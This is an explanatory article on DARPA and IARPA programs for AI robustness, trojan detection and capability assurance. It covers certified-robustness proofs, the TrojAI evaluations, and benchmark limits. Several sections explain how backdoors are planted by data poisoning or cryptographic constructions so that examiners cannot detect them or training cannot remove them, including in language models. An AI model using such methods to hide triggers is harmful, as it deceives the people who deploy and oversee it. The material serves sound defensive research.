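# DARPA and IARPA programs on AI robustness, assurance and trojan detection

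## The two agencies, their programs and the problems they set

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the United States military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the country's intelligence agencies. Both run programs that pay universities, companies and laboratories to work for a few years on a problem that a government manager has defined. Since 2017, several of these programs have dealt with the reliability of artificial intelligence. Their researchers study whether a system keeps working when someone disturbs its inputs (robustness), whether a model that someone else trained hides deliberate sabotage (trojan detection), and what evidence would justify relying on a system under stated conditions (assurance).

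Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which engineers adjust a model's numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Much of the difficulty arises because engineers did not write the resulting rule down, so no one can check it by reading it.

### How a program runs

Each program starts with a program manager on a limited term. DARPA's managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and choose the challenges and milestones. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* describes a similar job. Programs there typically last three to five years, and the manager is responsible for the goals, test criteria and funding.

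At DARPA, the manager must first answer eight standard questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which DARPA's *Structured for innovation* presents as a way to decide whether a risk is worth taking. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch to the agency's leaders and thirty for questions, according to the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). If the leaders approve, the manager drafts a public call for proposals, known as a Broad Agency Announcement. The agencies call the outside teams that win the work "performers."

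In February 2019, IARPA briefed prospective bidders on TrojAI, its program on hidden sabotage in trained models. Its partner, the U.S. Army Research Office, published the call on 2 May. The *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gave applicants four weeks to send a concept paper with at most three pages of technical content, and only applicants with the best-ranked papers could submit a full proposal. The plan was modest, with two years of work for eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year.

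The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the performer teams, with universities working under them. Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022), for instance, announced that the university was on a team with SRI and Stony Brook University.

Some programs divide the work into technical areas so that different teams can take on different parts. DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them well. It had three technical areas, according to XAITK, the website of a software toolkit for explainable AI. One group of teams built models and interfaces that give users reasons for an output. Another applied psychological research on what makes an explanation useful. The third area was evaluation, using problems in data analysis and autonomous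 systems.

Managers also set numerical targets. At every stage of TrojAI, performers were to close half the gap between random guessing and perfect detection before moving on to a harder stage. A separate test and evaluation team built the test models, kept them secret and ran the performers' software on its own machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories shared this work. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the team did not send out the test models because performers could then have intervened by hand, or even solved the problem themselves, and the program aimed to develop automatic detection.

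The 2019 call said that TrojAI's performers were not competing with each other, but the test team soon ranked their entries on a public leaderboard. IARPA extended the program in 2022 and added trojan removal to the original task of detection. The performers finished in December 2024, and the test teams were due to finish in early 2025, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The final report came out in January 2026.

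### Deceptive inputs and hidden triggers

An adversarial example is an input altered so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the standard illustration, in which researchers changed the look of a stop sign in a way that would not confuse a human driver, but a vision model of the kind used in self-driving cars read it as a 45 mph speed limit. An attacker with access to the model's weights can calculate how each small change to the image shifts the model's answer, and keep making the changes that push it toward an error. DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) because existing defenses stopped only the attacks their designers had in mind.

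A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone has deliberately hidden in the model itself. The Army Research Office's call also uses a stop sign as its example. An attacker adds a few pictures to the training data that show stop signs with a yellow square on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but it reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a yellow sticky note on it, which acts as the trigger. This method, called data poisoning, is the usual way to insert a trojan, though an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly.

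A good trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the owner will notice the fault during testing. It also helps if the attacker controls when the trigger appears. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the military example of a model that sorts soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

Trojans and adversarial examples can look identical from the outside, since in both cases a sticker can make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attacker plants a trojan by tampering with the model and chooses its trigger in advance. To create an adversarial example, the attacker instead searches a finished, untampered model for a weakness left by ordinary training.

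The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a buyer who receives only the finished model cannot see its history. A detector that searches for a small patch able to change a model's answers will sometimes find one in a clean model. The Army Research Office expected such false positives and planned to reduce them by training the test models with published defenses against adversarial examples, and by using triggers above a minimum size that would work from many angles and in different light. These measures helped only partly. Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a major problem throughout, and that many came from ordinary classification errors that involved no attacker.

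### Assurance and capability measurement

Assurance requires both evidence and argument. If an army wants a driverless supply truck, a record of 10,000 miles without an accident is a test result. An assurance argument would consist of a claim with its conditions, such as that the truck will stop for a person in the road in daylight at up to 30 mph, and an explanation of why each part of the system supports that claim and what happens when a part fails.

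Learned components make this hard. When DARPA (2022) announced ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), it said that systems built on explicit rules and logic allow assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty, while data-driven learning lacks transparency and robustness. It therefore asked for hybrids of the two. An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, had also worked on safety arguments for vehicles with learned components.

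Capability measurement has a simpler aim, which is to determine what a model can do and when it will fail. Suppose a language model answers 90 of 100 arithmetic word problems correctly, but only 60 when the names and the order of sentences are changed. The first score then measured something narrower than the ability to do arithmetic word problems. DARPA's *AIQ* makes this objection to the current practice of giving AI systems quizzes designed for people, even though there is no reason to expect the same answers after a simple rewording.

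DARPA set up Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) to test the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what a system is capable of, when the capability will appear and why. SRI International received a contract under the program on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025).

### How to score a trojan detector

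A TrojAI detector takes in a model and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the model contains a trojan. In an invented example, a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If the user treats every model scoring above 0.5 as trojaned, the detector misses one trojan and raises one false alarm. With a cutoff of 0.35, it catches all three trojans, still with one false alarm. With a cutoff of 0.65, it raises no false alarms but misses one trojan.

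ROC-AUC sums up a detector's performance over all possible cutoffs. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the cutoff moves from high to low, and AUC is the area under that curve. An easier way to get the same number is to pair every trojaned model with every clean one and find the fraction of pairs in which the trojaned model has the higher score. Here there are nine pairs. The trojaned models at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher in all three of their pairs, and the one at 0.4 scores higher in two but falls below the clean model at 0.6. The trojaned model therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, for a ROC-AUC of 0.89. A detector that guesses at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.0.

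TrojAI's original measure, specified in the 2019 call, was the log score, or cross entropy. If *p* is the stated probability that a model has a trojan, the score is −ln(*p*) when it has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0 and always answering 0.5 gives 0.693, so the target of closing half that gap was 0.347. The six invented scores average 0.479, which is better than guessing but short of the target.

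Dividing all six probabilities by ten leaves their order and the ROC-AUC of 0.89 unchanged, but raises the log score to 1.40, about twice as bad as guessing. A detector can therefore rank the models well and still get a poor log score because its probabilities are badly scaled. Confident mistakes also raise the log score sharply. If a detector gives a clean model a probability of 1.0 of having a trojan, the penalty is infinite, while at 0.9 it is only 2.3. Reese and colleagues report that performers spent much time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip the extreme ones. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

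The change had drawbacks, because ROC-AUC does not show where to set the cutoff and does not account for how rare trojans are. In some stages described in the original call, only 2 percent of the models would carry a trojan. Among 1,000 models at that rate, a detector that catches 90 percent of the trojans and wrongly flags 10 percent of the clean models would raise 116 alarms, of which 98 would be false. In the datasets the test team later built, roughly half the models had trojans. A high ROC-AUC on those datasets is good evidence that a detector can distinguish models with trojans from clean ones, but much weaker evidence that a buyer could act on a single alarm.

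### The programs in outline

SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), one of two smaller IARPA programs that dealt with other weaknesses, was about privacy. A trained model can reveal facts about its training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses the model's outputs to reconstruct training data, such as a face. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training set, which can reveal a person's diagnosis if the set consists of patients with one disease. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) reported that IARPA wanted models that resist such attacks. The agency had posted a draft call on 11 December 2018 and took comments until the end of January, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*.

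BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) concerns large language models. IARPA's *BENGAL* page lists three topics: made-up answers, sources that someone has corrupted, and leaks of sensitive information, including secrets that a user pieces together from harmless facts. Weslan Hansen of the news site MeriTalk listed a fourth, bias detection, which is not on IARPA's page even though the program's name includes bias.

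The start date is also unclear. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) lists two planned twelve-month phases, the second optional. IARPA's program page now describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026, but Hansen, reporting from a 2024 conference, wrote that the work had already begun. The table uses IARPA's date.

Two of DARPA's later efforts depart from the usual pattern. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was an open contest, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest yet for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. SABER is meant to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find their weak points (DARPA, *SABER*). The only public funding figure for SABER comes from *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). A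 dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Program | Agency | Dates and status | Question | Kind of evidence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017–2021 | Can AI systems give users reasons they can use? | Trials in data analysis and autonomy | — |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Call in 2017; ended | What justifies confidence in vehicles that learn? | Safety arguments, vehicle demonstrations | — |
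| SAILS | IARPA | Draft call December 2018 | Can a model keep its training data private? | Resistance to privacy attacks | — |
| GARD | DARPA | Announced February 2019; ended | Can defenses stop broad classes of deceptive input? | Theory, attack-and-defense experiments | — |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Call in May 2019; work from 2020; performers finished December 2024 | Does a finished model hide a trojan, and can anyone remove it? | Blind tests on purpose-built models | — |
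| ANSR | DARPA | Call in June 2022 | Can hybrids of learning and logic support assurance? | Demonstrations in military scenarios | — |
| AIxCC | DARPA | 2023–2025 | Can software find and repair flaws in other software? | Open contest | Cash prizes |
| AIQ | DARPA | SRI contract May 2025 | Can mathematics guarantee what a model can do? | Proofs and measurement | — |
| BENGAL | IARPA | Call in November 2023; two years from 2026 | How can analysts use language models safely? | Prototypes, independent tests | — |
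| SABER | DARPA | BAE Systems contract reported February 2026 | How vulnerable are AI systems on the battlefield? | Attacks on military systems by a red team | $3.9 million (BAE Systems contract) |

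## Proofs about robustness and about undetectable trojans

DARPA's February 2019 call for GARD proposals asked for theory as well as working defenses. The call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race in which new attacks kept beating new defenses, and noted that recent theory suggested such attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable. A proof can end the race within its assumptions, because it covers every attack of a stated kind, including those not yet invented. Researchers have since proved that some robustness can be guaranteed, though usually not much, and that some trojans cannot be detected by any practical test.

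### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable safety margin. To classify an image, the user makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy and takes the most common answer. The noise is much larger than an attacker's small change, so the noisy copies of the altered image closely resemble those of the original, and the vote cannot shift far.

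Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier assigns a share pA of the noisy copies to the winning class and a share pB to the runner-up. The winner then stays the same under any change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Since 90 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by just under 0.64, or a hundred values by just under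 0.064 each, without changing the result.

Among all classifiers that put 90 percent of the noisy copies in the winning class, the worst case is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's push. For that classifier, a push of length δ lowers the winner's share to Φ(1.28 − δ/0.5), which reaches one half when δ is 0.64. Misleading any of the others takes a push at least that long. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius, since the real classifier might be the one with the flat boundary.

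Because the theorem assumes nothing about the classifier's design, the method worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to which other certification methods had not scaled. However, it greatly reduced accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 49 percent of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67 percent. At a radius of 3.0, those figures fell to 12 and 44 percent. The user has to estimate the vote shares from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

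A certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, and the answer may already be wrong. It is also little help against stickers, because turning a 5-by-5 patch of a color image from black to white changes the image by a distance of 8.7, far outside a certified radius of 0.64.

### Certificates against patches

Levine and Feizi (2020) defend against stickers in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. They blank out all but one vertical band of the image at a time, rather than adding noise, and count the classifier's votes from all the bands. An attacker who controls a small square can affect only the bands that the square touches. The paper acknowledges funding under GARD's call number, HR001119S0026.

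A patch *m* pixels wide touches *m* + *s* − 1 of the possible bands of width *s*. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, are 32 pixels wide, which gives 32 bands if they wrap around the edge. With bands 4 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 8 of them. At worst, the attacker moves all 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 16. A vote of 25 to 7 is safe because it could become 17 to 15 at worst, but a vote of 23 to 9 gets no certificate because it could become 15 to 17.

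The certificate is exact because the method involves no random sampling, and it takes only 32 runs of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified correct answers for 57.6 percent of images against 5-by-5 patches, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.8 percent. The previous certified method had certified 30.3 percent, with an ordinary accuracy of 47.8 percent. On ImageNet, with 42-by-42 patches, they certified 13.9 percent, and ordinary accuracy was 44.6 percent. The certified figure was about the same as the accuracy of the best uncertified defense after a stronger attack had cut it to 14 percent, though that defense classified 71 percent of unaltered images correctly. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), later researchers combined the method with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and got better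 certified accuracy with less computation.

The proof covers one square patch, anywhere in the image, up to a size fixed in advance. Two separate 5-pixel patches could touch 16 bands, so a certificate against both would need a unanimous vote. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises this kind of objection for medical images, where artifacts may be irregular, overlapping or scattered. The proof also does not cover a faint change to the whole image, which affects every band. Levine and Feizi tried such an attack, and their classifier was somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended one.

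### Why guarantees weaken as inputs grow

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), also with GARD funding, proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that smoothing can guarantee very little protection against faint changes to every pixel of a large image. When a change is measured by the most it does to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the input. For ℓp norms with *p* above 2, it shrinks as 1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*).

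A classifier that uses only the sum of all the pixel values shows why. Independent noise mostly cancels out in the sum, so its effect grows only as √*d*. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the same direction shifts the sum by ε*d*, so an ε of about σ/√*d* is enough to match the effect of the noise. A certificate that uses only the vote shares has to hold for every classifier with those shares, including this one.

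An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the certified radius falls by a factor of seven. For the earlier example of R = 0.64, the guarantee for each pixel value is about 3 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and less than half a step on ImageNet, a change too small for an ordinary image file to record.

Cohen and colleagues had hoped that larger images would tolerate more noise, since neighboring pixels share much of their information. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the same CIFAR-10 pictures at different resolutions, but the effect was not enough to preserve the guarantee on ImageNet. They also point out that people usually use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail.

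Their main theorem applies when the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel and the certificate uses only the top two vote shares. Noise that adapts to the input might do better. The theorem also doesn't limit the ℓ2 radius, but *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues in which that radius has a factor of 1/√*d* too. The factor matters if the total noise stays fixed as images grow. If every pixel gets the same Gaussian noise whatever the image size, the total grows as √*d* and cancels the factor. Because these guarantees were so narrow, defenses without proofs were still well worth pursuing, and GARD tested those by experiment.

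### Trojans that no efficient test can find

TrojAI investigated whether an examiner can tell if a finished model hides a trojan. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that sometimes an examiner can't, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan-approval model from an outside firm. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

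A trojan is undetectable here if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. In the black-box version, the examiner can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, the examiner also has the weights and the training data.

The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so testing on them does not reveal the trojan. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even an examiner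 with the weights cannot detect the trojan by searching for an input that triggers it. However, the construction does not hide the checking routine, so someone who studies the weights might recognize it.

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker draws the random weights from a rigged distribution with a hidden periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to any input then flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the model's answer. Distinguishing the rigged weights from normally drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker can follow the client's training procedure on the client's own data, so verifying the training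 would not help unless the client also controlled the random numbers. A similar construction, for networks with the common ReLU activation, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

These theorems show what a capable attacker could do, but not that typical trojans are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning, the usual method, would probably leave detectable traces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that their white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended white-box undetectability to much more general networks, including language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two identically behaving programs was scrambled.

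*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the cryptographic approach to modern image networks, including transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger, statistical form of white-box undetectability, which holds regardless of the examiner's computing power.

### Removal without detection

A buyer could instead try to remove any trojan from every model without testing for one first, for example by training the model further. But in their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

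They also showed that a form of randomized smoothing can neutralize triggers that change the input by much less than the added noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe another way to defeat smoothing, in which the attacker corrupts the model's answers throughout the neighborhood of a chosen input. The noisy copies would then agree on the wrong answer, which could even receive a large certified radius.

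Their alternative is to query the model at random points across the range of inputs, where a model that is accurate on average will nearly always be right. Suppose the correct rule is 3*x* + 2, but an attacker has made the model output 0 at *x* = 10. The buyer queries the model at 4 and 7, gets 14 and 23, and extends the line to get the correct answer at *x* = 10, which is 32. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median protects against an occasional wrong output. The buyer gets a sound answer without learning whether the model had a trojan.

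This works only because the buyer knows that the correct rule is close to a straight line. The proofs also cover rules close to polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, but they require a known distribution of inputs. Recognizing a stop sign has no such simple formula. Even for linear rules, the basic method can magnify the model's ordinary errors in proportion to the number of input values. Reese and colleagues concluded that defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean for the image and language models in TrojAI's repair rounds.

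### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Another option is to keep the suspect model and check each input before acting on the result. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyzed this at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They set it up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f*.
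2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds an altered function *f\** that differs from *f* at the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f\** with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases impossible to distinguish.

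With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's outputs and compares the two functions on the input in question. A small sample will probably miss the few altered points, so the new function will reflect the clean behavior. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote.

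If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defense. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits are general enough that an attacker can scramble the altered function to hide the change.

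Defense is sometimes much easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random input has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular endpoint 20 questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep endpoint, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one. This proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Researchers don't yet know whether an efficient defense exists for shallow circuits, which are more general than decision trees.

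The learning-based guarantee is weak for large neural networks. Their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. It also does not cover an attacker who chooses a particular trigger in advance, such as a yellow square on a stop sign.

### What poisoned labels can hide

The attacker in that game writes the altered function directly, while someone who poisons data can influence the model only through its training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this restriction helps the defender. If a model learns a hidden rule for recognizing triggers from poisoned labels, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

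Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one experiment, the hidden rule depended on whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. In another experiment, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models largely memorized their training examples, but on new inputs both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance.

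The theorem does not apply if the attacker edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers used in training or tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key. It also covers only reconstructing the hidden rule, not deciding whether a model has a trojan. The biggest practical obstacle is that the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, and a buyer with only the finished model has none. Kaneko tried to generate them with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for triggers. When the trigger was one secret string, or two that had to appear together, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When the trigger required ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

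## AIQ: predicting what a model can do from mathematics and measurement

DARPA announced AIQ in May 2024 (DARPA, 2024). The program, managed by Patrick Shafto, seeks guarantees about what a generative model can do and when it will fail. These would be much broader than the guarantees from randomized smoothing, which cover one input and small changes to it. In its 4 June call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA acknowledged that no methods for giving such guarantees existed.

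### What a benchmark score guarantees

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 questions at random from a large pool, and a model gets 95 right. If the model's accuracy on the whole pool were 89.8 percent, it would get 95 or more right about one time in twenty. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model's accuracy on the pool is at least 89.8 percent. With 950 right out of 1,000, this lower bound rises to just under 94 percent. The calculation works for any model because it assumes nothing about how the model produces its answers.

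However, the guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same pool. Suppose 30 percent of the questions that users ask are of a kind missing from the pool. The model could get all of those wrong and still have scored 95 on the test, so the guarantee for real use falls to 0.7 × 89.8, or about 63 percent. If users reword every question and the pool contained only the original wordings, the test guarantees nothing, though the model may do just as well on the new wordings.

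The evaluator could add rewordings to the pool. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which derives a more elaborate statistical certificate, notes that the pool can contain any prompts, even those written to defeat a model's safety training. The certificate fails only if the mix of questions changes afterwards, but nobody knows in advance what mix a general-purpose chatbot will receive.

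Researchers disagree about how much rewording a prompt affects a model. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzed 132,000 prompt variations and found that minor changes in wording could drastically change performance, though prompts that worked better on average were also more stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the decisions of four language models when prompts were reworded. One model reworded 285 prompts, and two others discarded any rewording that changed the meaning or barely changed the words, which left 262. Other rewordings might still have an effect, according to the paper. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a score will stay the same when prompts are reworded.

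The bound also assumes that nobody used the test to choose the model. If a developer tries 1,500 versions, each with a true accuracy of 89.8 percent, about 75 will score 95 or more by luck, and the developer will pick one of those.

A programming contest in the summer of 2026 shows how far a test result can mislead. Participants, some using AI coding agents, competed to write the fastest code for a standard matrix calculation on graphics chips. One made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. The winning entry ran 107 times faster than the organizers' baseline, and the top five entries all passed every accuracy test in the contest. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the winner failed 155 of 1,050 test cases when researchers retested the five with the contest's own input generator and checker. Two of the others failed about a third of the cases, and the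 baseline passed every case. One likely cause is that the entries were heavily selected using a limited set of tests.

Scores can also mislead when a component goes into a larger system. *FastKernels* (2026) tested AI agents that write small, speed-critical programs for graphics chips. Speedups of up to 6.6 times on the small programs shrank to at most 1.25 times for the complete system, and only 20 percent of the winning sets of programs ran correctly there without changes. Part of the shrinkage occurs because making a fifth of a job 6.6 times faster makes the whole job only 1.2 times faster. But the agents' ranking changed too, and one agent that ranked below another on the isolated tests scored three times higher in the complete system.

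Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators wrongly treat benchmark results as direct measurements. A score is evidence of a capability only under some theory of what it means to be capable, and most evaluators leave that theory unstated. They show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

The AIQ call gives the example of abilities that researchers thought appeared suddenly and unpredictably as models grew, until later work traced the jumps to poorly chosen scores. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten digits of an answer are right, and the digits are right or wrong independently. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply, so whether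 a capability looks predictable can depend on the choice of measure.

### Three levels of capability

The call divides the problem into three levels, each with its own kind of prediction.

At the level of a specific problem, researchers predict how a model will do on problems similar to ones it has already been tested on. If a model correctly answers "What is 17 + 25?", they might predict how it will do when the numbers change, or when the question is about 17 apples and 25 more. To check a method, they hold back some of the test results, predict them from the rest and compare the predictions with the actual results. The program's target is a prediction within 5 percent of the test value. If the 5 percent is a share of the score, a prediction for a true score of 80 percent must fall between 76 and 84 percent.

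A class of problems contains all the problems that one capability covers, such as all arithmetic word problems. The call divides these classes by language ability, type of problem and subject. Teams are scored on whether they correctly predict the model's responses. The call also covers how capabilities combine. Suppose a model converts currencies correctly 90 percent of the time and adds prices correctly 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will total a bill in two currencies correctly 81 percent of the time. Without that assumption, the evaluator can guarantee only 80 percent, because the two kinds of error may never occur on the same bill. Both figures assume that the model does each step as well in combination as it does alone.

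At the level of a natural class, researchers instead start with a class of problems and predict which model will handle it best. The call's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, language models from Meta and Microsoft, would perform better on logical reasoning. Ideally, a theory would let them predict this from a model's design alone, before anyone paid to train it.

### Theory teams and testing teams

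DARPA split the work between teams that develop theories and teams that test them, and barred any organization from doing both. It expected mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or statisticians to lead the theory teams. The theory teams' job is to prove results about how performance on tested cases carries over to untested ones, and to write software that applies those results. The testing teams run that software on large datasets and check its predictions. A government group helps design the tests.

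The call leaves the choice of mathematics open but suggests several starting points. One is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change. Suppose the probability that a model answers correctly can fall by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance between two questions. If the probability is 0.8 on a tested question, it is at least 0.6 on any question two units away. It is hard to find a measure of distance for which such a limit holds and is small enough to be useful. Another starting point is scaling laws, formulas fitted to the performance of smaller models and used to predict that of larger ones.

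Theories have to work on more than one kind of model. The call specified Llama and at least one other model from a list that included image models and models that handle both text and images. The testers were also to "close" these public models by training them further, presumably so that the theory teams would face models they had not seen.

AIQ was planned as two 18-month phases, each ending in an evaluation. The first phase covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of model design. The call gave 15 January 2025 as a start date for budgeting, but SRI International's contract dates from May 2025. The first phase would therefore have ended between July and November 2026, depending on the start date.

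*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), from the software company Kitware, describes the testing side. Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to build MAGNET, a toolkit that will compare the theory teams' predictions with the results of current, full-scale models and generate difficult test questions from outside the original subject areas. For each system tested, the company plans an "evaluation card" that records the claim, its conditions and the details of the test. The card is meant to serve as a contract between developers and evaluators. It addresses the weakness of the random-sample bound, since a guarantee is of little use to someone who doesn't know which questions it covers.

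### What the teams have produced

Few results are public, and none shows whether the theory teams can meet the 5 percent target. In July 2026, Shafto gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning on the program's first year. The abstract of Shafto's *Combining theory and benchmarks* refers to "promising avenues forward" but gives no findings or numbers. It also states that there is still essentially no way to guarantee, or even predict, how a model will perform in deployment.

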